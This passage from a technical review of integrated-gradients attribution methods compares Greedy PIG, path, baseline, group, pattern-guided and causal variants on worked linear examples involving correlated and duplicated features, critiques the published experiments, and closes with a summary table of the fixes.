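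The pointing game is better evidence because Greedy PIG doesn't optimise it directly. Axiotis and colleagues arranged confidently classified pictures into 25 two-by-two grids and computed scores for each of the four classes in a grid, which gave 100 tests. A method passed a test if most of its top 15,000 pixel values lay in the quarter showing that class. Greedy PIG passed 83% of the tests and integrated gradients passed 66%. If the tests are independent, this gap is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the test only checks whether a method finds the right picture, not how it ranks correlated pixels within that picture.

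### Graph edges and advertising data

Axiotis and colleagues also scored the edges of a graph. They used a graph neural network that classifies each node from its own features and those of its neighbours, and gave each edge a mask entry. They kept only some of the edges and measured the trained network's accuracy on three datasets. Greedy PIG preserved accuracy better than integrated gradients and two kinds of random selection. Removing more than half of the edges had a negligible effect on accuracy. As in the image experiments, they kept the network fixed, so the results measure how accurate it remains when inputs are missing.

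The experiment on advertising data comes closest to ordinary feature selection. The Criteo dataset records whether people clicked on online adverts and has 39 features, according to Yasuda and colleagues. Axiotis and colleagues trained a neural network on a random subset of the data, scored the features over many rows and kept the top k. They then trained a new network on those features alone. The table gives the new network's lowest validation loss, where lower is better.

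| Method | 5 features | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 39 gradients | 0.4827 | 0.4641 | 0.4605 | 0.4533 |
| Greedy PIG, 1 gradient per round | 0.4728 | 0.4629 | 0.4551 | 0.4508 |
| Greedy PIG, 5 gradients per round | 0.4723 | 0.4627 | 0.4531 | 0.4509 |

Greedy PIG has the lowest loss in every column, but the improvement is only 0.3% to 2.2%. All the methods used the same amount of data to compute their scores. The table doesn't include the spread over repeated runs, so we can't tell whether the smallest differences would remain after retraining. One gradient per round does about as well as five, as the calculation for linear regression would suggest.

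Because the final network is new, a method does not benefit from finding inputs that produce strange outputs in the old network. The small improvement here is therefore more informative than the large one on images. The experiment does not include a comparison with Sequential Attention, which Yasuda and colleagues had already tested on Criteo data. In their experiments, it beat the other selection methods whenever it chose at least 15 features.

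Axiotis and colleagues motivate Greedy PIG with correlated and duplicated features, but none of these experiments varies the correlation or duplicates a feature. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, and advertising features may be too, but recomputing the scores could also help because of interactions between uncorrelated features. For example, if the function is x₁x₂ and the features are independent, selecting x₁ raises the score of x₂ from half the product to all of it. Adding copies of the top Criteo features and retraining the first network would have tested the main claim directly.

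### Later greedy methods

Later papers also score features in light of earlier selections, but they test their own methods, not Greedy PIG. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) applies this idea to the internal features of neural networks. It keeps the features with clearly high scores and reranks only those near the cutoff. Each borderline feature gets a bonus if it interacts positively with the selected ones, which the method estimates from a sample of eight partners. It ignores negative interactions to avoid penalising redundant features. Reranking only the borderline features takes less computation than rescoring everything, but the method never reconsiders features far below the cutoff.

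LIMA, a method from *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025), divides an image into regions and selects them greedily. It allows for regions that are redundant, that help only in combination or that make the result worse. In tests on eight large models, LIMA improved the standard measure for adding regions by an average of 36.3% and the one for removing regions by 39.6%. These gains are again on measures close to what the search optimises. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) itself describes search methods as closely aligned with such tests.

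PhaseWin speeds up greedy selection by scanning all regions only at the start of each phase. It discards weak candidates and compares the promising ones in small groups, so the number of model runs grows linearly with the number of regions instead of quadratically. It produces nearly the same results as full greedy search on image classification, object detection and captioning.

Gu and colleagues also examine the two-sided criterion that LIMA and similar methods use. If G(X) is the model's response to a set of regions X, and U is the set of all regions, the criterion is

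F(X) = G(X) + [G(U) − G(U without X)]

The first term rewards regions that are sufficient by themselves, and the bracket rewards regions whose removal lowers the response. Gu and colleagues prove that F cannot be submodular, except in the trivial case where every region's gain is constant. A region adds the same amount to F whether it is added first or last. Submodularity requires that this amount never grow as other regions are added, so it would have to stay the same throughout.

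Least squares with fixed coefficients is an example of this trivial case. A feature's gain in F is the sum of its ordinary gains when it comes first and when it comes last. This sum is twice the feature's fit score and doesn't change as other features are selected. For rooms, it is −0.35 + 0.25 = −0.10, whether or not the search has already selected area. Greedy search with the two-sided criterion would therefore reproduce the integrated-gradients ranking in every round and keep the negative score that Greedy PIG removes.

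## Other fixes: paths, baselines, groups, patterns and causal graphs

Methods other than Greedy PIG change the path, the baseline, the gradients or the rule that assigns credit. Most were designed for other problems, such as speckled maps of image pixels, and were rarely tested on correlated features. But the small examples from earlier sections are enough to check whether a method removes negative scores or stops duplicated features from changing the ranking.

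### Why the path can't change a linear prediction score

Let γ(t) be any smooth path that starts at the baseline x′ when t = 0 and reaches the input x when t = 1. The score of feature i along this path is

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) × dγᵢ/dt dt

In a linear model the gradient equals the coefficient bᵢ everywhere, so we can take it outside the integral. The feature's rate of change then integrates to its total change, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the score is bᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) for every path. If a path overshoots and comes back, the extra credit cancels. The score is also the same for every path when the function is a sum of functions of single features, such as the target in the ocean benchmark.

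So with a fixed baseline, no path can remove the interference sensor's prediction score of −3 or stop two copies of a feature from splitting its prediction score.

Fit scores do depend on the path, because the masks interact. In the house-price regression, the fit score of rooms is −0.35 + 0.6a, where a is the average value of the mask for area while the mask for rooms rises from 0 to 1. On the straight path, a is 1/2 and the score is −0.05. Rooms gets a positive score on any path that switches area on early enough for a to exceed about 0.58. On every path, the scores of rooms and area sum to 0.65.

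### Paths that follow the model's gradients

The method in *Guided Integrated Gradients* is designed to keep the path out of steep regions, where irrelevant pixels can pick up credit. At each step it moves only the features with the smallest absolute gradients, typically the lowest 10% of those that haven't reached their input values. The paper attributes this noise partly to correlated gradients, meaning that gradients at different points of the path resemble each other, not that the features are correlated in the data.

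On the house-price masks, this rule makes the negative score worse. The gradients start at 1.4 for area and −0.1 for rooms. The gradient for rooms stays smaller in magnitude, so the method switches rooms fully on before it changes area. Rooms then score −0.35 and area 1.00. The rule doesn't help with copies either. In the regression with two equal copies of A, the copies always have equal gradients and move together, so they still score 0.18 each and B still ranks first with 0.25.

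The published tests compared the scores with objects that people had marked in photographs. For one ImageNet model, AUROC rose from 0.655 with ordinary integrated gradients to 0.712. On retina images, it fell from 0.833 to 0.619, and rose to 0.863 only when the researchers forced the path to return to the straight line at 20 points. These tests measure whether the scores fall on the right part of the picture, so they provide little evidence about correlated features.

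*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) changes both the path and the baseline. The path starts at the input and moves in small steps, each in the direction that most quickly makes the network's internal representation resemble that of a reference input from another class. The end point of the path is the baseline. Zhuo and Ge wanted to reduce noise and avoid an arbitrary baseline, and they report better results than existing methods on images, questions and factory data.

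Because the baseline moves, this method can change the scores for a linear prediction. A linear model has no hidden layers, so we use its output as the representation. For the sensor readings (4, 3) and a reference with an output of 0, the steps lower x₁ and raise x₂ by equal amounts until they reach (3.5, 3.5). The scores are then 1 × 0.5 and −1 × (−0.5), which are both +0.5. In general, each feature's share of the output change is proportional to its squared coefficient, so no two scores can have opposite signs.

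The negative score is gone, but the interference sensor now gets as much credit as the main one. The squares also make duplicating a feature more damaging. Suppose A and B both equal 1 and have coefficients of 0.6 and 0.5. With a reference output of 0, they score 0.65 and 0.45. Replacing A with two copies that have coefficients of 0.3 each gives each copy 0.23 and B 0.64. The total for A therefore falls from 0.65 to 0.46 under this method, while ordinary integrated gradients keeps it at 0.6.

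### A theorem about cancelling scores

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, call their method Geodesic Integrated Gradients. A geodesic is a shortest path, and they measure length by how much the model's output changes. Their formula for the length of a path reduces to

∫₀¹ |df(γ(t))/dt| dt

which is the total distance that the output travels up and down along the path. They state a theorem: the absolute scores add up to the absolute change in the output if and only if the path is a geodesic. If this were true, a geodesic would rule out negative scores whenever the output rises.

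A linear function disproves the theorem. Take f = x₁ − x₂, with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (2, 1). Every path gives scores of 2 and −1. Their absolute values add to 3, but the output changes by only 1. The theorem's conditions hold, since the gradient is (1, −1) everywhere and a geodesic exists. The straight line is a geodesic because the output rises steadily along it from 0 to 1, and no path can be shorter.

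The error in the proof is the assumption that a geodesic always runs parallel to the gradient. Under this definition of length, moving perpendicular to the gradient adds no length because the output doesn't change. The straight line to (2, 1) is therefore still a shortest path, even though it moves partly in that direction. A path that always ran parallel to the gradient would stay on the line x₂ = −x₁ and never reach (2, 1). Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that their measure of length is degenerate, meaning that some movements have zero length, but their proof uses the geometry of a non-degenerate measure.

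The converse is also false. For f = x₁ + x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), every path gives scores of 1 and 1, so the absolute scores add up to the output change of 2. This holds even for a path that goes to (2, 2) and then back to (1, 1), where the output rises by 4 and falls by 2, for a total movement of 6. The mistake in the proof is to conclude from the sign of an integral that the integrand never changes sign.

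Three weaker statements are still true. First, for any path, the absolute scores add up to the absolute output change exactly when no two scores have opposite signs. Second, this condition holds if the path runs parallel to the gradient without reversing, because each feature's contribution is then a square times a factor with a constant sign. The path to (3.5, 3.5) in the sensor example did this, but such a path usually can't join two points chosen in advance. Third, a path along which the output never reverses is a shortest path. The output can't rise and then fall along such a path, but one feature can still push it up while another pushes it down.

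Nor would it always be desirable to rule out negative scores, since that would hide the subtraction in x₁ − x₂.

The algorithms differ from the theory. For inputs with few features, Salek and Enguehard connect neighbouring data points, multiply each connection's length by the average size of the gradient, regardless of its direction, and find the shortest route through this network. For images, they start with a straight line and push it away from steep regions. The printed formula subtracts the penalty for steepness, which would pull the path towards those regions, so the sign must be a mistake.

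On 100 photographs, masking the top-ranked pixels lowered the class probability more than with ordinary integrated gradients (0.27 against 0.21 on a summary score covering different amounts of masking). Each picture took about 14 minutes instead of one second, and the results have no confidence intervals. Better paths may well help networks whose output depends irregularly on the input, but the experiments didn't vary the correlation between features or add duplicate features.

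Salek and Enguehard also describe two earlier methods that use the data to choose a path. Enhanced Integrated Gradients (2020) uses a path through neighbouring data points, and Manifold Integrated Gradients (2024) uses a generative model to keep the path among realistic inputs. Both take correlation into account, because a realistic path keeps correlated features consistent with each other. The choice of path can change the scores for a neural network that behaves strangely on unrealistic inputs, but not for a linear model.

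### Averaging over baselines

Expected Gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. In a linear model, averaging bᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) over the baselines gives bᵢ times the feature's difference from its mean, which is the ordinary prediction score with the mean as baseline. The interference sensor therefore still scores −3, and the copies still split their credit.

Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, uses only some of these baselines. He wants to explain why a prediction differs from the one the model would make with no information about the case, which for a regression is the average outcome. Many inputs produce that prediction, and he averages over the ones found in the data, giving the most weight to those whose predictions are closest to it. The method is abbreviated CIG, as is Causal Integrated Gradients, an unrelated method described below.

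Canonical Integrated Gradients doesn't help in the sensor example, where the scores are again 4 and −3. The neutral rows are those where y = 0, and the interference still averages zero among them because it is independent of y. Hentschel notes that for linear models with normally distributed features, averaging over neutral inputs gives the same result as averaging over all inputs.

The same question arises for fit scores. For a row with input x, target y and baseline x′, the score of feature i for the negative squared error is

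bᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (2y − f(x) − f(x′))

We now average this over the rows and over baselines drawn independently of them. With standardised variables, xᵢy and xᵢf(x) both average rᵢ, by the normal equations. In Expected Gradients, x′ᵢf(x′) also averages rᵢ, so the score is bᵢ(2rᵢ − rᵢ + rᵢ), or 2bᵢrᵢ. In Canonical Integrated Gradients, f(x′) is zero, so the score is still bᵢrᵢ. Expected Gradients doubles every fit score because the prediction for a random row is a worse starting point than the mean. Rooms score −0.10 with Expected Gradients and −0.05 with Canonical Integrated Gradients.

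The baseline matters more in nonlinear models. Hentschel's first example is f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where the features are independent standard normal variables. The average prediction is 2, but the prediction for the average input is 1, so scores computed with a mean baseline add up to the wrong total. Expected Gradients scores add up to the right total and average 0 for each feature over the dataset. Canonical Integrated Gradients gives averages of 0.44 for x₁ and −0.44 for x₂. The average for x₂ is negative even though raising x₂ always raises the output, because inputs with neutral predictions tend to have above-average values of x₂.

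The neutral baselines are also more alike, which saves computation, because Expected Gradients needs nearly four times as many baselines for the same precision. But the features in this example are independent, so it doesn't test how the method handles correlation.

### Scoring features as groups

Scoring the copies of A as a group ranks A above B again, and scoring near-duplicates as a group avoids the unstable split of the score between them. In the sensor example, the two sensors together have a prediction score of 4 − 3 = 1, which equals y, the quantity the instrument was meant to measure.

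However, a group's score doesn't show how the features in the group interact. Area and rooms together have a fit score of 0.65, which doesn't show that rooms correct the prediction from area.

Someone also has to choose the groups, and correlations alone don't determine them. If feature 2 has a correlation of 0.9 with both feature 1 and feature 3, the correlation between features 1 and 3 can be as low as 0.62. In that case, with a cutoff of 0.8, a rule that links features in a chain would put all three in one group. A rule that requires every pair to pass the cutoff would separate features 1 and 3, and would have to put feature 2 with one of them.

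*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes software that forms the groups automatically and computes Owen values, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. The Owen value averages only over orders in which the members of each group are consecutive. In the coin-toss example, three extra copies of the first feature had lowered its total from 0.65 to 0.59. If the feature and its copies form a group, their total stays at 0.65, and the other two features keep their scores of 0.15.

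However, Owen values don't remove negative fit scores in a linear regression with fixed coefficients. The proof for the Shapley value used only the fact that, for any two features, each comes before the other in half of the orders. This is still true when groups stay together, so the Owen value of feature i is also bᵢrᵢ for any grouping.

### Patterns learned from the data

Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, deal directly with features that cancel noise. They start from the observation that a model's weights point away from the noise and not towards the signal. Their remedy is to multiply each weight by a number from a "pattern", which measures how strongly the feature varies with the output. In a linear model the pattern is

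pᵢ = covariance of feature i with the output ÷ variance of the output

In a network, the method computes patterns layer by layer from the inputs that activate each unit, then integrates the modified gradients along the usual straight path. For a linear model, this multiplies the ordinary score by pᵢ.

Schwarzenberg and Castle's test case has the same structure as the two sensors. The output is x₁ − x₂ = y. Its covariance with x₁ equals its own variance and its covariance with x₂ is zero, so the pattern is (1, 0) and the scores change from 4 and −3 to 4 and 0. They also added a plateau to the function, where the gradient is zero. PatternAttribution, the older method the patterns come from, gives x₁ no credit there because it uses only the gradient at the input. The combined method passes both tests, while ordinary integrated gradients passes the plateau test but gives credit to the noise in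 x₂.

The score of 4 for x₁ still includes the interference of 3, though. Without the −3 to balance it, the scores add up to 4 although the output is 1, so the method doesn't satisfy completeness.

For features that are only partly suppressors, the formula leads back to an old measure. In a least-squares model with standardised variables, the covariance of feature i with the prediction is rᵢ and the variance of the prediction is R². The modified coefficient is therefore

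bᵢ × pᵢ = bᵢrᵢ / R²

which is Hoffman's relative weight from 1960. For rooms it is −0.05/0.65, or −0.08, instead of −0.5. The negative score shrinks but survives. Copies still split their credit, since each copy of A has a modified coefficient of 0.30 and B has 0.41.

Schwarzenberg and Castle compared the method with nine others on 50,000 images by replacing the highest-scoring patches with their average colour. The network's confidence fell fastest under the method's ranking. They mention that researchers dispute this kind of test. The test also doesn't check whether the method avoids suppressors in photographs.

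### Moving credit along a causal graph

Causal Integrated Gradients needs a graph with an arrow from each feature to the features it directly affects. Michiels and colleagues treat every feature as a function of its parents in the graph plus a remainder that the parents don't explain. They estimate these functions by training a second model to predict each feature from its parents. The score of feature i is then the sum of two parts:

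direct = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ × ∂γᵢ/∂α dα

indirect = sum over children j of ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xⱼ × ∂γⱼ/∂γᵢ × dγᵢ/dα dα

Here F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The term ∂γᵢ/∂α is the part of feature i's movement that its parents don't explain, and dγᵢ/dα is its total movement. The term ∂γⱼ/∂γᵢ measures how much child j changes when feature i rises slightly. This version follows effects along one arrow of the causal graph, and an extended version follows them along two.

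The inputs along the path still lie on the straight line, but the method changes which feature gets the credit when a feature moves because its parent moved. It can therefore change the scores for a linear prediction, which a new path cannot do.

In Martin and Haufe's diabetes example, eating 40 more units of carbohydrates than average had a prediction score of −6.4. If the graph has an arrow from carbohydrates to glucose, the carbohydrate score also includes the effect of raising glucose by 0.4 × 40 = 16. Glucose has a coefficient of 0.4, so this indirect effect adds 6.4 and brings the total to zero. The remaining credit goes to the part of the glucose reading that the meal doesn't explain, which is what a doctor would want to know.

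For the two sensors, everything depends on the graph. With readings of 4 and 3 and interference that has three times the standard deviation of y, the scores are:

| Arrow in the graph | Main sensor x₁ | Interference sensor x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −3 |
| From x₂ to x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| From x₁ to x₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The scores in each of the three rows add up to the output of 1. The second row is ideal for someone who wants to separate signal from noise, but it depends on x₂ being the interference itself. If x₂ is the reading of a separate instrument, neither reading causes the other, so the correct graph has no arrow between them and the scores are 4 and −3 again. Michiels and colleagues warn that the method counts the effect of an unmeasured common cause as part of a feature's direct effect.

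They didn't apply the method to fit scores, but the house-price regression suggests it would work well for them. With an arrow from area to rooms, rooms get credit only for the part of the room count that area doesn't explain. That part has a variance of 0.64 and the coefficient is −0.5, so rooms score 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16. Area scores 0.49. With the arrow reversed, rooms score 0.01 and area scores 0.64. These scores equal the increases in R² when the model is refitted as each feature is added in causal order, and none is negative. The refitted Shapley shares average over both orders, which isn't necessary if we know the direction of the arrow.

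Adding a causal arrow from one copy to the other also undoes the dilution of their scores. The first copy completely determines the second in the graph, so for a row where A equals 1, the first gets the whole prediction score of 0.6 and the second gets zero, whether the coefficients are 0.3 and 0.3 or 1.0 and −0.4. But two records of the same temperature don't cause each other, so the choice of arrow is as arbitrary as which copy the lasso keeps.

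The tradeoff is that the method no longer guarantees a score of zero for a feature the model never uses. If the model reads only x₂ and the graph has an arrow from x₁ to x₂, then x₁ gets credit. Janzing and colleagues would call this a mistake. Michiels and colleagues chose it deliberately and say their method is for finding causes in the data, not for debugging a model.

They also write that no earlier variant of integrated gradients addressed dependence between features. But the pattern-guided method, which has used covariances since 2020, did so, as did the two methods that route the path through realistic inputs. The claim should be limited to causal dependence, since those methods use statistical dependence and not a causal graph.

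### Tests with known and uncertain graphs

The first test of Causal Integrated Gradients used random graphs with 100 to 1,000 features. The target was a weighted sum of a random 20% of the features plus noise, and the model was a lasso. Michiels and colleagues calculated how much setting a feature to its observed value instead of its baseline value would change the lasso's output once the effects had spread through the graph. They then compared these changes with each method's ranking of the features.

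For features without parents, the agreement was nearly perfect. A causal version of the Shapley value did almost as well, and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. This is expected because the lasso is linear, so a feature with a coefficient of zero always scores zero with ordinary integrated gradients, even if it drives several features that the lasso uses. The benchmark therefore confirms that the method computes the intended causal effects, but it doesn't show that the ordinary scores describe the lasso wrongly. In the main comparison, the method was given the true formulas linking the features, but it did almost as well when it had to learn them.

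In the second test, a neural network predicted how far simulated cells had developed from the activity of about 2,400 genes. A perfect ranking would put the transcription factors, a set of genes that control the others, at the top. Causal Integrated Gradients scored about 98 with the true graph, on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The best of the other methods was the software that computes Owen values for groups of correlated genes.

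The true graph is a large advantage, since it contains the information about which genes control which. Michiels and colleagues therefore checked whether the method only reproduced the graph. It ranked the right control genes highly in each of six stages of development, although the graph was the same throughout, while ordinary integrated gradients did so in none. They also damaged the graph among the main control genes:

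| Change to the graph | 25% of arrows | 50% of arrows | 75% of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| False arrows added | 96 | 95 | 94 |
| Arrows removed | 93 | 90 | 70 |
| Arrows reversed | 79 | 62 | 51 |

False arrows do little harm because the second model learns that they carry no effect. A reversed arrow is worse because the two genes are correlated, so the model finds a strong relation and assigns credit in the wrong direction. This is a concern in practice because we often can't tell from correlations which way an arrow should point.

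The third test used real immune cells, some treated with interferon, a protein that triggers a defence against viruses. A network learned to tell treated from untreated cells using 6,941 genes. Nobody knows the true graph, so Michiels and colleagues took one from a database of published gene interactions. Their method ranked transcription factors that respond to interferon higher than ordinary integrated gradients did, with an enrichment score two to three times as large.

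This is weaker evidence than it seems. Transcription factors are the parents in the database's graph, so moving credit from children to parents favours them in any case. Ordinary integrated gradients did better on another measure. Among its top ten genes, 94% to 100% differed in activity between treated and untreated cells, depending on the cell type, compared with only 34% to 52% for Causal Integrated Gradients. Michiels and colleagues explain that genes that control others often change little themselves. A biologist looking for what starts the response might prefer the list from Causal Integrated Gradients, whereas someone who wants to know which genes distinguish treated cells from untreated ones would be better off with the ordinary scores.

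### The fixes side by side

The table covers all the fixes discussed so far. Its entries on symptoms refer to the linear examples unless they mention another case.

| Fix | Negative scores | Reordering by copies | Property given up | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted R² shares | Removes them from the fit | Copies still split the credit | Zero for features the model doesn't use | A new model for every subset |
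| Largest marginal gain | Removes them from the fit | Every copy keeps the full score | Scores that add up to the total | A new model for every subset |
| Ridge or elastic net | Removes only those from unstable coefficients | Copies become equal but still split the credit | The best fit to the training data | A penalty size |
| Averaging over models | Can remove those that differ between models | Steadier order, but equal copies still split the credit | Scores for the one model in use | Many trained models |
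| Greedy PIG | Often removes them from the fit, never from linear predictions | Other copies drop out after the first if one copy is enough | Scores that add up across rounds | More gradients |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | No help, and worse for the fit of rooms | No help | Equal treatment of interchangeable features in every function | Nothing extra |
| IG² | Gives all linear prediction scores the same sign | Makes the loss of rank worse | A baseline fixed in advance | A reference input from another class |
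| Geodesic Integrated Gradients | No help for linear predictions | No help for linear predictions | Speed | Sampled points or a tuned search |
| Expected Gradients | No help | No help | A single baseline that people can inspect | A sample of the data |
| Canonical Integrated Gradients | No help | No help | A single baseline that people can inspect | Data with predictions near the average |
| Groups | Hides them inside the group | Restores the total | Separate scores within the group | A choice of groups |
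| Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients | Zero for uncorrelated suppressors, smaller for rooms | No help | Scores that add up to the output change | Covariances from the data |
| Causal Integrated Gradients | Removes them in the diabetes and house-price examples | One copy gets all the credit if an arrow joins them | Zero for features the model doesn't use | A causal graph |
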